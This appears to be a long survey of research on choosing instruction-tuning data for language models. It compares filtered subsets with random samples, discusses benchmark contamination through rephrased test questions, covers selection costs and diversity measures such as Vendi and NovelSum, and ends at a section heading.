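The choice of training settings can decide which dataset looks better. Moon, Seo and Lim (2025), in *Call for Rigor in Reporting Quality of Instruction Tuning Data*, compared LIMA with the 1,000 longest Alpaca examples under 16 combinations of settings, using two values each for the learning rate (the size of each adjustment to the model), the schedule for changing that rate, the number of examples per update, and the number of passes through the data. With the same base model and tests, the long Alpaca answers did better under at least five combinations and LIMA did better under at least two.

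Training settings could matter more than the choice of data. When Llama 2 7B was trained on LIMA with two different settings, one version beat the other by 146 wins to 27 on 180 requests, a score of 1.66 on the scale where 1 is a draw. One of the larger gains from data selection in Shen's experiment was a score of 1.45, for a model trained on the longest 1,000 examples against one trained on the full Alpaca dataset.

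Moon and colleagues surveyed ten papers that trained Llama 2 7B on 1,000 examples. Seven made three passes through the data, and the other three made eight or fifteen. With 128 examples per update, three passes give only 24 updates. Moon and colleagues' best settings used fifteen passes, so many studies had probably undertrained their models. With those settings, the long Alpaca answers were arguably better than LIMA, as Zhao and colleagues had reported.

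Using the same settings for both datasets doesn't solve the problem when their sizes differ. Three passes through all of Alpaca take about 1,200 updates, fifty times as many as for a subset of 1,000. Zhao and colleagues made fifteen passes through their subsets and three through the full dataset, which narrows the gap in updates but makes the number of passes differ. Moon and colleagues recommend finding the best settings for each dataset and then comparing the results. Judging for one of their searches cost $11.25, though the training costs more.

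### Test questions in the training data

Style affects scores less on tests with definite answers, but those scores are unreliable if the student model has already seen the questions. Developers usually look for test questions in the training data by searching for shared strings of words. *Rethinking Benchmark and Contamination for Language Models with Rephrased Samples* (Yang, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) showed that a reworded question can easily pass this check. For example, one GSM8K problem begins with Janet's ducks laying 16 eggs per day. If the problem is reworded throughout, so that the ducks "produce 16 eggs each day", a search for ten matching words in a row finds nothing.

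The researchers trained models with 13 billion parameters on rephrased test questions. Llama 2's score rose from 54.8 to 85.9 on MMLU and from 28.7 to 95.3 on GSM8K. CodeLlama, a version of Llama 2 for programming, rose from 36.0 to 81.1 on HumanEval, where GPT-4 scored 67.0. Training on Chinese translations of the MMLU questions raised the score nearly as much as training on English rephrasings.

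They had planted those questions deliberately, but a teacher model can also introduce test questions by accident if it memorized a benchmark during training. Yang and colleagues found rephrased versions of about 21 of the 164 HumanEval problems (12.8%) in CodeAlpaca, a programming dataset written by GPT-3.5. Their method uses embeddings to find the training examples most similar to each test question, then asks a strong model whether any of them rephrases it.

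Human-written training data can also overlap with test data. Zhao and colleagues found several of LIMA's wikiHow questions in HellaSwag, a test of common sense, and left that test out of their main comparison.

Test questions that leak into the training data can distort a filtering experiment in either direction. A small subset leaves out most of the leaked questions, so a model trained on it may score lower than one trained on the full dataset without being less capable. A method that selects examples similar to a test may instead keep the leaked questions, which would inflate the score.

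### Separating ability from style

To find out whether a filter improves ability, a developer would remove rephrased test questions from the whole pool before drawing any subset. The developer should then compare a model trained on the filtered data with one trained on a random sample and one trained on a random sample with the same mix of answer lengths. If the length-matched sample works just as well, the filter was mostly selecting for length. The developer should also tune the training settings separately for each dataset, using requests that don't appear in the final test, and train on each dataset several times with different random seeds.

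The judge should come from a developer that supplied neither the teacher nor the filter. It should compare each pair of answers in both orders, and the results should include raw and length-controlled win rates. Rewriting all the answers in one plain style before judging would help, though in Li and colleagues' test it removed only about half of the bias. Human judges are a useful check if they know enough to spot mistakes.

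On tests with definite answers, the prompt should include the same few worked examples for every student. Otherwise, one student may score higher only because its training data taught it to reply with a single letter. The comparison should also include the base model without instruction tuning, because a student that beats the others may only have lost less ability in training. A student trained on filtered data has gained some ability if it solves more new problems than the length-matched student, but a lead only in raw win rates probably reflects style.

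Shen's experiment has several of these features, including a random sample, shared training settings and the base model's scores. But it has no length-matched sample, and OpenAI's models wrote the Alpaca data, graded it and judged the student models.

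## Whether filtered subsets beat random samples

Some researchers would skip the scoring and draw examples at random. If a subject makes up 1% of a large pool, a random sample of 10,000 will almost always contain between 80 and 120 examples of it. The sample keeps the pool's mix of subjects, tasks and styles, including those that nobody labeled. Drawing it takes almost no compute and avoids a scorer's biases, such as the AlpaGasus filter's bias against code.

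A random sample keeps the pool's faults too. If a fifth of the pool's answers are wrong, about a fifth of the sample's will be as well. The argument for random sampling therefore applies mainly to large, varied pools that are already fairly clean. In such a pool, a scorer has few bad examples to remove and may do harm by distorting the mix.

### Six methods on two large pools

Most rankers first succeeded on datasets about the size of Alpaca. In *Rethinking Data Selection at Scale*, Xia, Yu and colleagues (2024) tried six methods on much larger pools, OpenHermes 2.5 and the English part of WildChat. OpenHermes 2.5 has over a million examples from 16 sources, most of them synthetic, and the WildChat subset has over 440,000 conversations.

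Four of the methods (IFD, cross-entropy, SelectIT and LESS) score examples one at a time. Cross-entropy favours answers with a high total loss. SelectIT has the model rate each example using several prompts and lowers the score if the ratings disagree. LESS aims to pick examples that would help with a target task. The other two methods consider the whole selection. DiverseEvol picks examples far from those already chosen, and ZIP picks text that makes the selection hard to compress, since repetitive text compresses well.

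Each method chose 10,000 examples from each pool, and Xia and colleagues drew five random samples of the same size. They trained Qwen2 7B and Llama 3 8B on every selection and averaged the scores on BBH, GSM8K, HumanEval, MMLU and IFEval:

| Selection | OpenHermes, Qwen2 | OpenHermes, Llama 3 | WildChat, Qwen2 | WildChat, Llama 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random, lowest to highest | 57.0–59.3 | 51.6–54.0 | 58.5–59.6 | 52.8–54.4 |
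| LESS | 55.5 | 50.8 | 53.8 | 53.5 |
| IFD | 55.1 | 48.7 | 57.4 | 53.1 |
| SelectIT | 58.0 | 51.8 | 58.7 | 51.2 |
| Cross-entropy | 54.0 | 47.6 | 60.4 | 54.1 |
| DiverseEvol | 59.6 | 53.5 | 59.7 | 52.1 |
| ZIP | 58.8 | 52.9 | 60.5 | 54.6 |
| Longest examples | 58.2 | 56.2 | 58.6 | 55.5 |
| All data | 59.7 | 57.2 | 61.7 | 54.6 |

Leaving length aside, the six methods produced 24 results. Five are above the best random sample, nine are within the random range, and ten are below the worst random sample. A method no better than chance would beat all five random samples about one time in six, or four times in 24. Methods that score examples one at a time produced nine of the ten results below the random range. ZIP did best, with two results above the range and none below it.

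Xia and colleagues also report that no method was significantly better than random selection. However, their test appears to pool scores from benchmarks on which the students scored from the 30s to the 80s. It could hardly have detected a gain of two points, so the table is better evidence than the p-values.

Some of the failures have an obvious cause. IFD selected very short instructions from OpenHermes, averaging 42 tokens, and Qwen2 scored 56.7 on MMLU after training on them, compared with about 68 after training on random samples. Cross-entropy selected long answers to simple requests, and training on those lowered Qwen2's GSM8K score from 72.4 to 55.0, while every random sample raised it above 81.

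The experiment was unfair to some methods. LESS needs a target task, but its target here was 1,000 random examples from the pool. Xia and colleagues simplified DiverseEvol to fit it into memory. They also left out methods that use an external judge, such as AlpaGasus and Deita, because of the cost of grading so much data. They repeated the experiment with 50,000 examples and again found no method that consistently beat random selection. But three of the Llama results on WildChat match those for 10,000 examples on every benchmark, which suggests a copying error.

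### Selection by length

Xia and colleagues borrowed Shen's idea of selecting by length, but first grouped the examples into clusters and then took the longest from each cluster in proportion to its size. Llama 3 did better when trained on this data than on any random sample or on data chosen by any of the six methods. On WildChat, it also beat the model trained on the whole pool. Qwen2 did about as well as it did with an average random sample on OpenHermes, and worse than that on WildChat.

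Xia and colleagues conclude that long texts help weaker base models most. But they fixed the number of examples, so choosing the longest ones also gave the student model more tokens to learn from. When Llama was trained on the longest OpenHermes examples, nearly two thirds of its lead over the average random sample came from IFEval, which counts twice in their overall score because it has a strict and a lenient version.

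### Methods that use an external judge

*Chasing Random* (Diddee and Ippolito, 2024) compared random sampling with selection by AlpaGasus, Deita, IFD and answer length, where the longest answers were kept. It trained LLaMA 7B in more than 60 configurations on selections from four datasets of 15,000 to 196,000 examples, with three random samples for comparison. On length-controlled AlpacaEval, only Deita consistently beat random sampling, and its lead shrank when the selection grew from 5,000 to 10,000 examples.

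The results often reversed when the selection size changed. On Dolly, a dataset written by Databricks employees, IFD was the best method with 5,000 examples and the worst with 10,000. Shen found a similar reversal on Dolly when selecting examples by ChatGPT's grades. The 1,000 highest-graded examples did slightly worse than a random 1,000 (0.98, where 1 is a draw), but the top 3,000 did better than a random 3,000 (1.16).

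The choice of test also mattered. Random samples gave the worst results on MMLU but were competitive on the average of seven tasks. There was little overlap between the methods that did well on AlpacaEval and those that did well on IFEval, although both are meant to test how well a model follows instructions. These pools were all fairly small, so pool size can't be the only reason that selection fails to beat random sampling.

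### Choosing from nearly six million examples

Ivison, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Large-Scale Data Selection for Instruction Tuning*, used the largest pools. They collected 5.8 million examples from the source datasets for Tulu 2, the predecessor of Tulu 3, without the downsampling its developers had applied. They used several methods to select training data for Llama 2 7B and tested the resulting models on seven benchmarks, including mathematics, programming, reading and chat.

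The first two columns of results below are averages over seven student models, each trained on 10,000 examples chosen for one benchmark. The last column shows results for a single student model trained on 326,000 examples and tested on all seven benchmarks.

| Method | 10,000 from 200,000 | 10,000 from 5.8 million | 326,000 from 5.8 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 40.9 | 40.7 | 44.5 |
| Random, balanced by source | 42.2 | 41.1 | 47.5 |
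| Highest perplexity | 34.2 | 30.4 | 36.6 |
| Middling perplexity | 39.4 | 38.9 | 41.3 |
| IFD | 38.7 | 35.8 | 35.7 |
| LESS | 44.2 | not run | not run |
| Embeddings (NV-Embed) | 42.7 | 41.6 | 45.3 |
| Embeddings (GTR) | 42.1 | 46.4 | 48.0 |
| RDS+ | 46.4 | 50.5 | 50.9 |

IFD and both perplexity methods did worse than random sampling throughout, and worse still when selecting from a larger pool. NV-Embed also declined with the larger pool, while only RDS+ and the GTR embeddings improved.

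About 71% of the pool came from one dataset, Open Orca, so a random sample was lopsided too. Balancing the sources, by taking equal numbers from each as far as possible, raised the score from 44.5 to 47.5 without any need to score individual examples. In a second pool, built from the sources of Tulu 3, balancing made almost no difference (74.7 against 74.6).

### How RDS+ works

RDS+ starts with a few examples of the target task, called queries. For GSM8K, Ivison and colleagues used eight. The student's base model reads each query and each example in the pool, including the answers. At every token, the model's last layer produces a list of numbers called a hidden state. RDS+ averages these to get an embedding of the text:

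$$e=\sum_{i=1}^{L} w_i h_i,\qquad w_i=\frac{i}{1+2+\cdots+L}$$

Here $L$ is the number of tokens, $h_i$ is the hidden state at token $i$, and $w_i$ is its weight. In a text of four tokens, the weights are 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4. Later tokens get more weight because their hidden states draw on more of the text.

The method then calculates the cosine similarity between every query and every example. It goes through the queries in turn, picking the most similar example still available for each, and repeats this until the selection is full. If one query is about fractions and another about train times, each gets the same number of examples, even if the pool's fraction problems all match their query more closely than its train problems match theirs.

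To build one dataset for several tasks, the method cycles through the tasks, adding the highest-scoring remaining example for each. An example's score for a task is its similarity to that task's closest query. Averaging the scores across tasks worked less well (47.9, against 50.9 for cycling) because GSM8K's similarities were generally higher than AlpacaEval's and would have dominated the selection.

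With 326,000 examples, RDS+ beat balanced random sampling by 3.4 points, plain random sampling by 6.4, and the human-curated Tulu 2 mixture by 1.4. More than half of the 3.4 points came from GSM8K, where RDS+ scored 35.2 and balanced random sampling scored 21.8. Its scores on MMLU and BBH were slightly lower. When Ivison and colleagues selected 939,000 examples from the Tulu 3 pool for Llama 3.1 8B, the lead over balanced random sampling was 1.4 points (76.1 against 74.7). They repeated only the random baselines, so this smaller lead is less certain.

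Unlike IFD and perplexity, RDS+ also had the advantage of queries drawn from the same tasks as the tests. With real WildChat requests as queries instead, it scored 47.8, almost the same as balanced random sampling. Queries from Arena-Hard gave 50.4 on the Tulu 2 pool but only 67.3 on the Tulu 3 pool, more than seven points below random. RDS+ works well for finding examples of a known task, but it doesn't seem to reliably measure how useful an example is in general.

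### Why gains from small pools fade

Alpaca is a single dataset with many wrong answers, so a crude filter can improve it. OpenHermes draws on many sources, and Xia and colleagues describe it as higher in quality than most earlier datasets. A filter has fewer faults to remove there, but it can still distort the mix of sources.

A larger pool also makes selection more extreme. Choosing 10,000 examples from 200,000 takes the top 5%, while choosing them from 5.8 million takes the top 0.17%. Every score partly reflects traits unrelated to usefulness, and these are likely to contribute more to the very highest scores. If such a trait is characteristic of one source, that source will fill the selection. In Ivison and colleagues' charts, IFD strongly favours ShareGPT conversations. The student trained on the 326,000 examples IFD selected did well in chat, scoring 57.4 on AlpacaEval against 43.2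 for balanced random sampling. But on SQuAD, a reading test that requires short answers, it scored 17.0 against 87.9.

Pandia, Misra and Ettinger (2026), in *Rethinking Data Selection*, measured this kind of distortion. They grouped the examples in a dataset into clusters by embedding and compared each cluster's share of the dataset, $P$, with its share of the selection, $Q$. The Jensen–Shannon divergence between them is

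$$\mathrm{JSD}=\tfrac12\sum_j P_j\ln\frac{P_j}{M_j}+\tfrac12\sum_j Q_j\ln\frac{Q_j}{M_j}$$

where $M_j$ is the average of $P_j$ and $Q_j$. It is 0 when the proportions match. If a dataset has two equal clusters and 90% of the selection comes from one of them, it is about 0.10.

Pandia and colleagues tested five measures of difficulty on three multiple-choice datasets, with Llama 3 8B and OLMo 2 7B as students. Random samples always had the lowest divergence and were often the best training data. Across methods and sample sizes, the correlation between divergence and accuracy ranged from −0.71 to −0.90. Some of that correlation may reflect size alone, since larger subsets tend to have lower divergence and to train better students.

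Chance can also create an apparent gain. Llama 3 scored between 51.6 and 54.0 when trained on Xia and colleagues' five random samples of OpenHermes, with a standard deviation of about 0.9. With that much variation, two models trained on different random samples would differ by two points or more about one time in eight. A researcher who compared a ranker with only one random sample could easily mistake such a difference for an effect of the ranking.

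### Selecting for a known task

Supporters of selection can reply that much of this evidence comes from using rankers to improve performance on all tasks at once. If a developer knows the task, the ranker can select data for it specifically. LESS was designed for this case. *A Critical Look at Targeted Instruction Selection* (Nayak, Rodriguez-Diaz et al., 2026) describes how LESS works and tests it with equal budgets and three random seeds.

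LESS estimates whether training on an example would reduce the student's loss on the queries. It first trains the student briefly on 10,000 random examples and saves four versions along the way. For each version, it calculates the query's gradient, which shows how changes to the parameters would affect the loss on that query. It also calculates the parameter update that each example in the pool would cause. It compresses both into lists of 8,192 numbers and compares their directions:

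$$\mathrm{Inf}(q,z)=\sum_t \eta_t\cos\!\big(g_t(q),\,u_t(z)\big)$$

To measure the influence of example $z$ on query $q$, LESS takes the cosine between the query's gradient $g_t$ and the example's update $u_t$ at each saved checkpoint $t$. It then sums these cosines, weighting each by $\eta_t$, the average learning rate at that stage. A positive cosine means that a small training step on $z$ should lower the loss on $q$. LESS can therefore find useful examples that embedding similarity would miss because they look nothing like the query.

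Nayak and colleagues sorted a pool of about 198,000 examples into ten bands by similarity to the queries and trained Llama 2 7B on 500 examples from each band. With LESS, the loss on the queries rose steadily from the closest band to the farthest, but with RDS+ or ordinary embeddings, the loss hardly followed the order of the bands. A lower loss did not always mean better answers. On four of the five tasks, the closest band by ordinary embeddings gave a better test score than the closest band by LESS.

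They then compared selections of 500 to 10,000 examples. LESS did best on BBH, TyDiQA (a multilingual reading test), and MMLU-Pro (a harder version of MMLU), while RDS+ did best on GSM8K. Random samples usually trailed at the smallest sizes, then caught up with many of the methods as the selections grew. In these results, LESS used the turn-taking rule from RDS+. LESS did consistently worse with its original rule, which takes the examples with the highest influence on any single query, perhaps because most of the selected examples were chosen for only a few queries.

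Nayak and colleagues also derive an upper limit on how much the best-matched subset can gain over a random one. The part of the limit that depends on the number of examples, $B$, shrinks roughly as $B^{-1/d}$, where $d$ is the number of dimensions in the embedding. With $d=5$, going from 500 to 10,000 examples would reduce that part by 45%. With the full 8,192 dimensions, it would fall by less than a tenth of a percent, so the formula explains the observed decline only if the data varies in far fewer dimensions. A simpler reason is also that a pool contains only so many close matches, so a larger selection has to include less relevant examples.

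The advantage of targeting was less consistent with newer data and student models. On the newer Dolci Instruct pool, no selection rule was reliably best, and RDS+ and ordinary embeddings matched or beat LESS on test scores. With newer student models, including Qwen3 4B and Olmo 3 7B, LESS still predicted the loss on the queries well but predicted test scores less reliably. In some cases, even the strongest methods failed to improve on the untrained model.

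The gain also depends on how much the target differs from the pool. *Train on Validation (ToV)* (2025) presents a method that chose about 8,000 examples for a known target and achieved lower test loss than random sampling. The improvement was small when the pool and the target came from the same dataset, as one would expect, because a random sample of that pool already resembles the target.

### General selection in 2025 and 2026

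When there is no single target, recent results disagree. In *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026), researchers scored 62,562 reasoning examples for how well structured their reasoning was, kept the top 15,607, and predicted in advance that this selection would beat a random one by more than two points. Training on the selected examples gave a score of 69.5, compared with 69.0 for an equally large random sample and 69.5 for the full set. An earlier comparison had suggested that smaller datasets were better, but those datasets also came from different collections.

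*From Instance Selection to Fixed-Pool Data Recipe Search for Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) compares selectors on one pool, using three base models with 1 to 3 billion parameters. Random subsets averaged 18.8, 39.4 and 45.0 on reasoning tests, compared with 17.9, 38.8 and 45.4 for the whole pool. The best individual selector varied with the task and the model. A search over combinations of selection steps outperformed every individual selector on all three models, but such a search has to try many recipes to find a good one.

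The best evidence that filtered subsets do beat random samples comes from methods that also control the mix of data. Mirza and colleagues' category quotas and Niu and colleagues' tree of tags both beat random samples of the same size. The quotas worked on a large pool drawn from eight sources, so their success can't be due to a small pool or a single noisy dataset. On MT-Bench, however, they only matched random sampling.

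Selection seems to help more when the data is noisier. Li and colleagues ranked instructions by how much the student model's answers diverged, and saw the largest gains on the step-by-step reasoning pool, which they describe as noisier than the others. On that pool, training on the selected examples beat training on the full pool by 4.9 points with Llama 3 and 3.3 points with Qwen2.5.

Pandia and colleagues selected examples without measuring quality or difficulty. They divided the data into as many clusters as they needed examples, or a fixed fraction of that number, and sampled from every cluster. On 50,000 examples from Tulu 3, they compared this with random sampling at five sizes on MMLU, BBH and HumanEval. The clustered samples did better in 11 of the 15 comparisons, tied in one and did worse in three. One of the worse results was on HumanEval with 5% of the data, where the student trained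 on clustered samples scored 31.8, compared with 36.5 for random samples. Selecting by difficulty could fail badly at small sizes. With 500 examples, the student trained on those with the highest perplexity scored 6.5 on HumanEval, compared with 30.8 for random data.

### Counting the cost of scoring

A comparison with equal numbers of training examples hides the cost of choosing them. Ivison and colleagues estimate the computation for a pool of $P$ examples and a selection of $D$, assuming that every example has the same length and that the student trains on the selection twice:

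| Method | Scoring | Training |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 0 | $12D$ |
| RDS+ | $4P$ | $12D$ |
| LESS | $18P$ | $12D$ |

One unit of compute is the number of parameters multiplied by the number of tokens in an example. When RDS+ selects 10,000 examples from a pool of 5.8 million, it uses nearly 200 times as much compute for scoring as for training. When it selects 326,000, the total is about 27 million units, enough to train on 2.3 million random examples instead. Ivison and colleagues find that RDS+ starts to be worth the extra compute at about this size. The student trained on those 326,000 examples did as well as one trained on the whole pool (50.9 against 50.8), which would take about 70 million units. The estimate may overstate the compute RDS+ needs, since reading each example once should take 2 units, not 4.

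By the same estimates, scoring a pool with LESS always requires more compute than training on all of it, which takes $12P$. LESS can therefore be worthwhile only if it produces a better student or the developer reuses the stored results for several tasks. A smaller scoring model would also reduce the compute needed. Nayak and colleagues found that a 135-million-parameter model could select data for larger students. In Ivison and colleagues' tests, data chosen by a 1.5-billion-parameter model gave an average of 61.9 across eight students, compared with 63.0 for data chosen by Llama 2 7B.

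Diddee and Ippolito give the costs in dollars for smaller datasets. The selection costs below don't include training the student afterwards.

| Dataset | Training on everything | AlpaGasus grading | Deita scoring | IFD scoring |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dolly (15,000) | $5 | $4 | $10 | $32 |
| Alpaca (52,000) | $16 | $13 | $34 | $111 |
| FLAN (88,000) | $29 | $21 | $57 | $188 |
| WizardLM (196,000) | $216 | $50 | $130 | $427 |

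IFD cost more than training on everything in all four cases, and Deita did in three. Grading with ChatGPT was the cheapest. At the same rate, grading a million examples would cost about $250, so cost was a weak reason for Xia and colleagues to leave out AlpaGasus. Some methods that avoid an external judge were far more demanding. DiverseEvol took five to seven days on eight processors, and ZIP took about a week to choose 50,000 examples. Xia and colleagues abandoned Nuggets because it would have needed more than 2,000 hours on 40 processors.

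A developer who trains many student models on the same pool can reuse ChatGPT's grades or Deita's scores for all of them. Scores that depend on the student are harder to reuse. Four of the five difficulty measures that Pandia and colleagues tested require a model already trained on the full dataset, so a developer can't use them to avoid that training.

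## Whether variety itself improves the student

Random samples do well partly because they keep a pool's variety, and several of the methods that beat them spread their choices across clusters or tags. This suggests that variety itself is useful, and it could help in several ways. A student that has practised many kinds of task may cope better with an unfamiliar one. When the budget is fixed, examples from a new domain may help more than additional examples from a familiar one. And if a diversity score could predict a student's results, a developer could choose between datasets without training on each. LIMA's comparison of Stack Exchange with wikiHow doesn't establish whether variety has any of these benefits, because the two sites differ in more than variety.

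### Learning to follow unseen instructions

*Only-IF* (Zhang, Wang and Charton, 2024) uses a task that needs no knowledge of the world. A small language model gets a string and a rule for changing it. Each rule applies only to the first match, so "an → ot" turns "banana" into "botana". The researchers varied the number of rules but always trained on a million examples, so the model saw each rule applied to 10,000 strings when there were 100 rules, but to only 100 strings when there were 10,000. They then tested it on rules that were not in the training data.

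The results changed abruptly with the number of training rules. Models trained on fewer than 300 rules consistently failed on new ones, even after seeing more than 3,000 examples per training rule. Models trained on more than 1,000 rules could apply new ones well. Elsewhere, the paper puts the minimum at 400 or 500 rules, so the threshold is approximate.

The variety of rules mattered as well as their number. When all the rules came from a narrow family, such as rules for strings in which every character repeats several times, the model failed on less restricted rules. Mixing several families helped if there were enough rules. Spreading the examples unevenly across rules did little harm with 10,000 rules or more, but with 1,000, accuracy fell sharply once many rules hardly appeared.

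These thresholds can't be carried over to instruction data because the models were tiny and had no pre-training on ordinary text, whereas a base model has already read many instructions. In an earlier paper, *Instruction Diversity Drives Generalization To Unseen Tasks* (2024), the same researchers acknowledge that their synthetic task leaves out pre-trained knowledge and natural language. They did find the same tendency when they fine-tuned Mistral 7B to apply algebraic rules. With 50,000 examples in every run, training on more rules gave better results on unseen rules.

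### Other domains within a fixed budget

Zhang and colleagues also tested real data. They fine-tuned DeepSeek-Coder 6.7B, a base model for programming, on 20,000 examples and averaged its scores on HumanEval, MBPP (another set of short programming problems), and stricter versions of both. The model scored 64.2 when all the examples were about programming. Replacing 2,000 of them with general requests from Alpaca raised the score to 67.1, slightly above the 66.4 it reached with 75,000 programming examples. Replacing 5,000 raised it only to 64.5.

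Nearly all of the gain came from HumanEval, where the model solved ten more of the 164 problems. Its MBPP score barely changed (75.7 to 75.4). The researchers also chose the best mixture by its test scores, which biases the comparison in its favour. However, a second base model, CodeQwen 7B, showed a similar pattern. Its score rose from 65.4 to 68.1 with 2,000 Alpaca examples and fell to 66.0 with 4,000. A small amount of general data probably helps a programming model understand requests.

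For general chat, they started with UltraInteract, a collection of maths, programming and logic problems, and replaced part of it with broader data. The student was Mistral 7B. The last column leaves out IFEval, the instruction-following test:

| Total examples | Data | All tests | Without IFEval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20,000 | UltraInteract only | 39.1 | 47.3 |
| 20,000 | 10,000 from OpenOrca | 44.9 | 49.0 |
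| 20,000 | 10,000 from Alpaca | 44.8 | 51.5 |
| 60,000 | UltraInteract only | 40.4 | 50.4 |
| 60,000 | 20,000 from OpenOrca | 45.6 | 49.8 |
| 60,000 | 20,000 from Alpaca | 40.6 | 47.9 |
| 80,000 | UltraInteract only | 41.7 | 51.6 |
| 80,000 | 20,000 from OpenOrca | 45.9 | 51.2 |
| 80,000 | 20,000 from Alpaca | 43.3 | 50.8 |

Broader data always raised the overall average, and a mixed set of 20,000 examples beat an UltraInteract set four times as large. But with 60,000 or 80,000 examples, most of the advantage came from IFEval, and the other scores fell slightly. Using only 10,000 OpenOrca examples avoided that loss, and the average without IFEval was 51.9 at both sizes. The broader data seems mainly to have improved instruction following, a skill that UltraInteract doesn't cover.

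A large dataset isn't enough if it lacks variety or good answers. Du and colleagues found that Llama 3 8B won 9.1% of AlpacaEval 2.0 comparisons after training on 6.47 million GenQA examples, less than half its win rate after training on 300,000 Magpie examples. But the two datasets came from different teacher models, so the result doesn't isolate the effect of variety.

### Scores for the variety of a dataset

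The tag counts and entropies used in domain audits need a list of categories, but other measures of variety need only a similarity score for each pair of examples. These scores form a matrix $K$, with a row and a column for every example and 1s on the diagonal. A simple measure is the logarithm of the determinant of $K$. For two examples with similarity $s$, the determinant is $1-s^2$, which is 1 if they are unrelated and 0 if they are identical.

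The determinant has an awkward property, which Friedman and Dieng (2022), in *The Vendi Score*, point out. It is 0 whenever a set contains a duplicate, however varied the rest may be. Their own measure avoids this. It divides $K$ by the number of examples, $n$, finds the eigenvalues $\lambda_i$ of the result, and takes the exponential of their entropy:

$$\mathrm{VS}=\exp\Big(-\sum_i \lambda_i\ln\lambda_i\Big)$$

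The eigenvalues add up to 1 and describe how the examples are spread over independent directions. For two examples with similarity $s$, they are $(1+s)/2$ and $(1-s)/2$. If the examples are identical, the eigenvalues are 1 and 0, the entropy is 0, and the score is 1. If they are unrelated, both eigenvalues are 0.5, the entropy is $\ln 2$, and the score is 2. A similarity of 0.5 gives a score of 1.75. The score can therefore be read as an effective number of different examples. When similarity is 1 within a domain and 0 between domains, the score equals the number of evenly filled domains calculated earlier.

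*Cousins Of The Vendi Score* (2023) generalises the Vendi score so that users can choose how much rare items count. If a set is 90% one item and 10% another, the ordinary score is 1.38. A version that is more sensitive to rare items gives about 1.90, and the version most sensitive to duplicates gives 1.11. The measured variety of a dataset therefore depends on this choice as well as on how similar its items are.

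Facility location, by contrast, measures how well a selection represents the pool it came from. For every example in the pool, it finds the most similar example in the selection, then adds up those similarities.

Yang, Nan and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Data Diversity for Instruction Tuning*, combine distance and density in a measure called NovelSum. It adds up the novelty of every example, which is

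$$v(x_i)=\sum_{j\neq i}\frac{1}{r_{ij}}\,\sqrt{\sigma_j}\;d(x_i,x_j)$$

Here $d$ is the distance between the embeddings of two examples, and $r_{ij}$ is the rank of $x_j$ among the neighbours of $x_i$, starting at 1 for the nearest. If three neighbours are at distances of 0.2, 0.4 and 0.8, dividing by rank gives 0.2, 0.2 and 0.27, so the distant one no longer dominates. The density factor $\sigma_j$ is large when $x_j$ lies in a crowded part of the pool. Yang and colleagues include it because maths and programming examples lie close together even when they teach different things.

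*Prismatic Synthesis* (Jung, Han and colleagues, 2025) introduces G-Vendi, a score that uses the Vendi formula but compares gradients instead of embeddings. For each example, the method computes how the weights of a small, 500-million-parameter model would have to change to make the answer more likely. It scales these gradients to the same length and compresses each to 1,024 numbers. Two examples count as similar if they would push the model in the same direction. LESS also compares gradients, but it uses them to find examples that match a target, while G-Vendi measures how much examples differ from each other.

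### How well the scores predict results

Yang and colleagues trained Llama 3 8B on 53 datasets of 10,000 examples and Qwen2.5 7B on 25. Jung and colleagues drew 300 subsets from two large synthetic pools, one for maths and one for natural language inference, in which a model decides whether one sentence follows from another. Each subset had between 10,000 and 100,000 examples. These are the correlations between the diversity scores and the students' results:

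| Measure | Chat, Llama 3 8B | Chat, Qwen2.5 7B | Maths | Inference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Log-determinant | 0.68 | 0.60 | – | – |
| Facility location | 0.77 | 0.08 | – | – |
| Vendi score, embeddings | 0.78 | 0.60 | 0.75 | 0.84 |
| NovelSum | 0.97 | 0.90 | – | – |
| G-Vendi | – | – | 0.90 | 0.89 |

The chat figures average two kinds of correlation. The others are rank correlations among subsets of similar size, so each uses only some of the 300. Nobody has compared NovelSum with G-Vendi on the same datasets.

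NovelSum's correlation of 0.97 is less impressive than it looks. The 53 datasets include some made by repeating 100 examples until there were 10,000, and others drawn from Alpaca and Dolly. On a scale that combines MT-Bench and AlpacaEval, the repeated sets scored lowest, at −1.35, followed by Dolly at −0.14 and Alpaca at 0.07. Five ways of choosing from the main pool, including random sampling, all scored between 1.05 and 1.32. Most of the spread is therefore between good and bad sources, and Alpaca's answers are worse as well as less varied. The correlation also depends on NovelSum's settings, and fell to 0.76 when the density factor was used instead of its square root.

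A fairer test uses the score to choose data from a single pool. Yang and colleagues did this by repeatedly adding the most novel example. Llama 3 8B trained on their selection scored 6.47 on MT-Bench, compared with 6.18 for a random sample, and won 78.1% of AlpacaEval comparisons, compared with 75.5%. GPT-4 judged both tests. The results give modest support to the idea that variety helps, and they fit Xia and colleagues' finding that methods that considered the whole selection did best.

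Jung and colleagues controlled quality better, because the same model wrote every example in a pool. But they had to create extreme subsets deliberately, since random samples from one pool have almost the same diversity. A correlation across such a wide range is weak evidence about the small differences between ordinary datasets. Jung and colleagues also warn that G-Vendi can't rank two datasets made by different processes, though many developers must choose between such datasets.

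The advantage of variety also depended on the test. On benchmarks unlike the seed data, 10,000 varied examples often beat 100,000 less varied ones. Dataset size mattered more on GSM8K and MATH, which supplied the seeds. Variety helped there too, but past a certain point, adding more didn't reliably raise scores.

### Varied topics and varied reasoning

Measures of variety based on embeddings and on gradients can rank the same datasets differently. To find out which measure to trust, Jung and colleagues generated two sets of maths problems, one from 10,000 seed problems and 100 personas, and the other from 100 seed problems and 10,000 personas. The persona-rich set had more varied settings and wording, but fewer kinds of reasoning.

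In samples of 10,000, the persona-rich set had a higher embedding-based Vendi score than the other set (24.5 against 22.0) but a lower G-Vendi score (51.9 against 63.2). The G-Vendi ranking matched the results on unseen benchmarks, where students trained on the persona-rich data scored 38.2 and the others 54.8. A problem about a nurse dividing 84 by 7 gives the student the same exercise as one about a beekeeper doing the same division. This is a serious problem for using personas to broaden maths data, though in advice or letter-writing, the person asking may change the task itself.

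Jung and colleagues turned the measure into a way of generating data. Their program clusters the existing examples by gradient, has a teacher write new ones, and keeps only those that fall into the smaller clusters. When they generated maths problems without this filter, the students stopped improving at around 50,000 to 100,000 examples, with or without personas. They used the filter to expand the dataset to a million examples. A 7-billion-parameter model trained on that dataset averaged 75.3 on seven maths tests, compared with 72.8 for DeepSeek's distilled model of the same size. DeepSeek's model scored lower even though its teacher had 671 billion parameters and the teacher that solved Jung and colleagues' problems had 32 billion.

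### Variety in the answers

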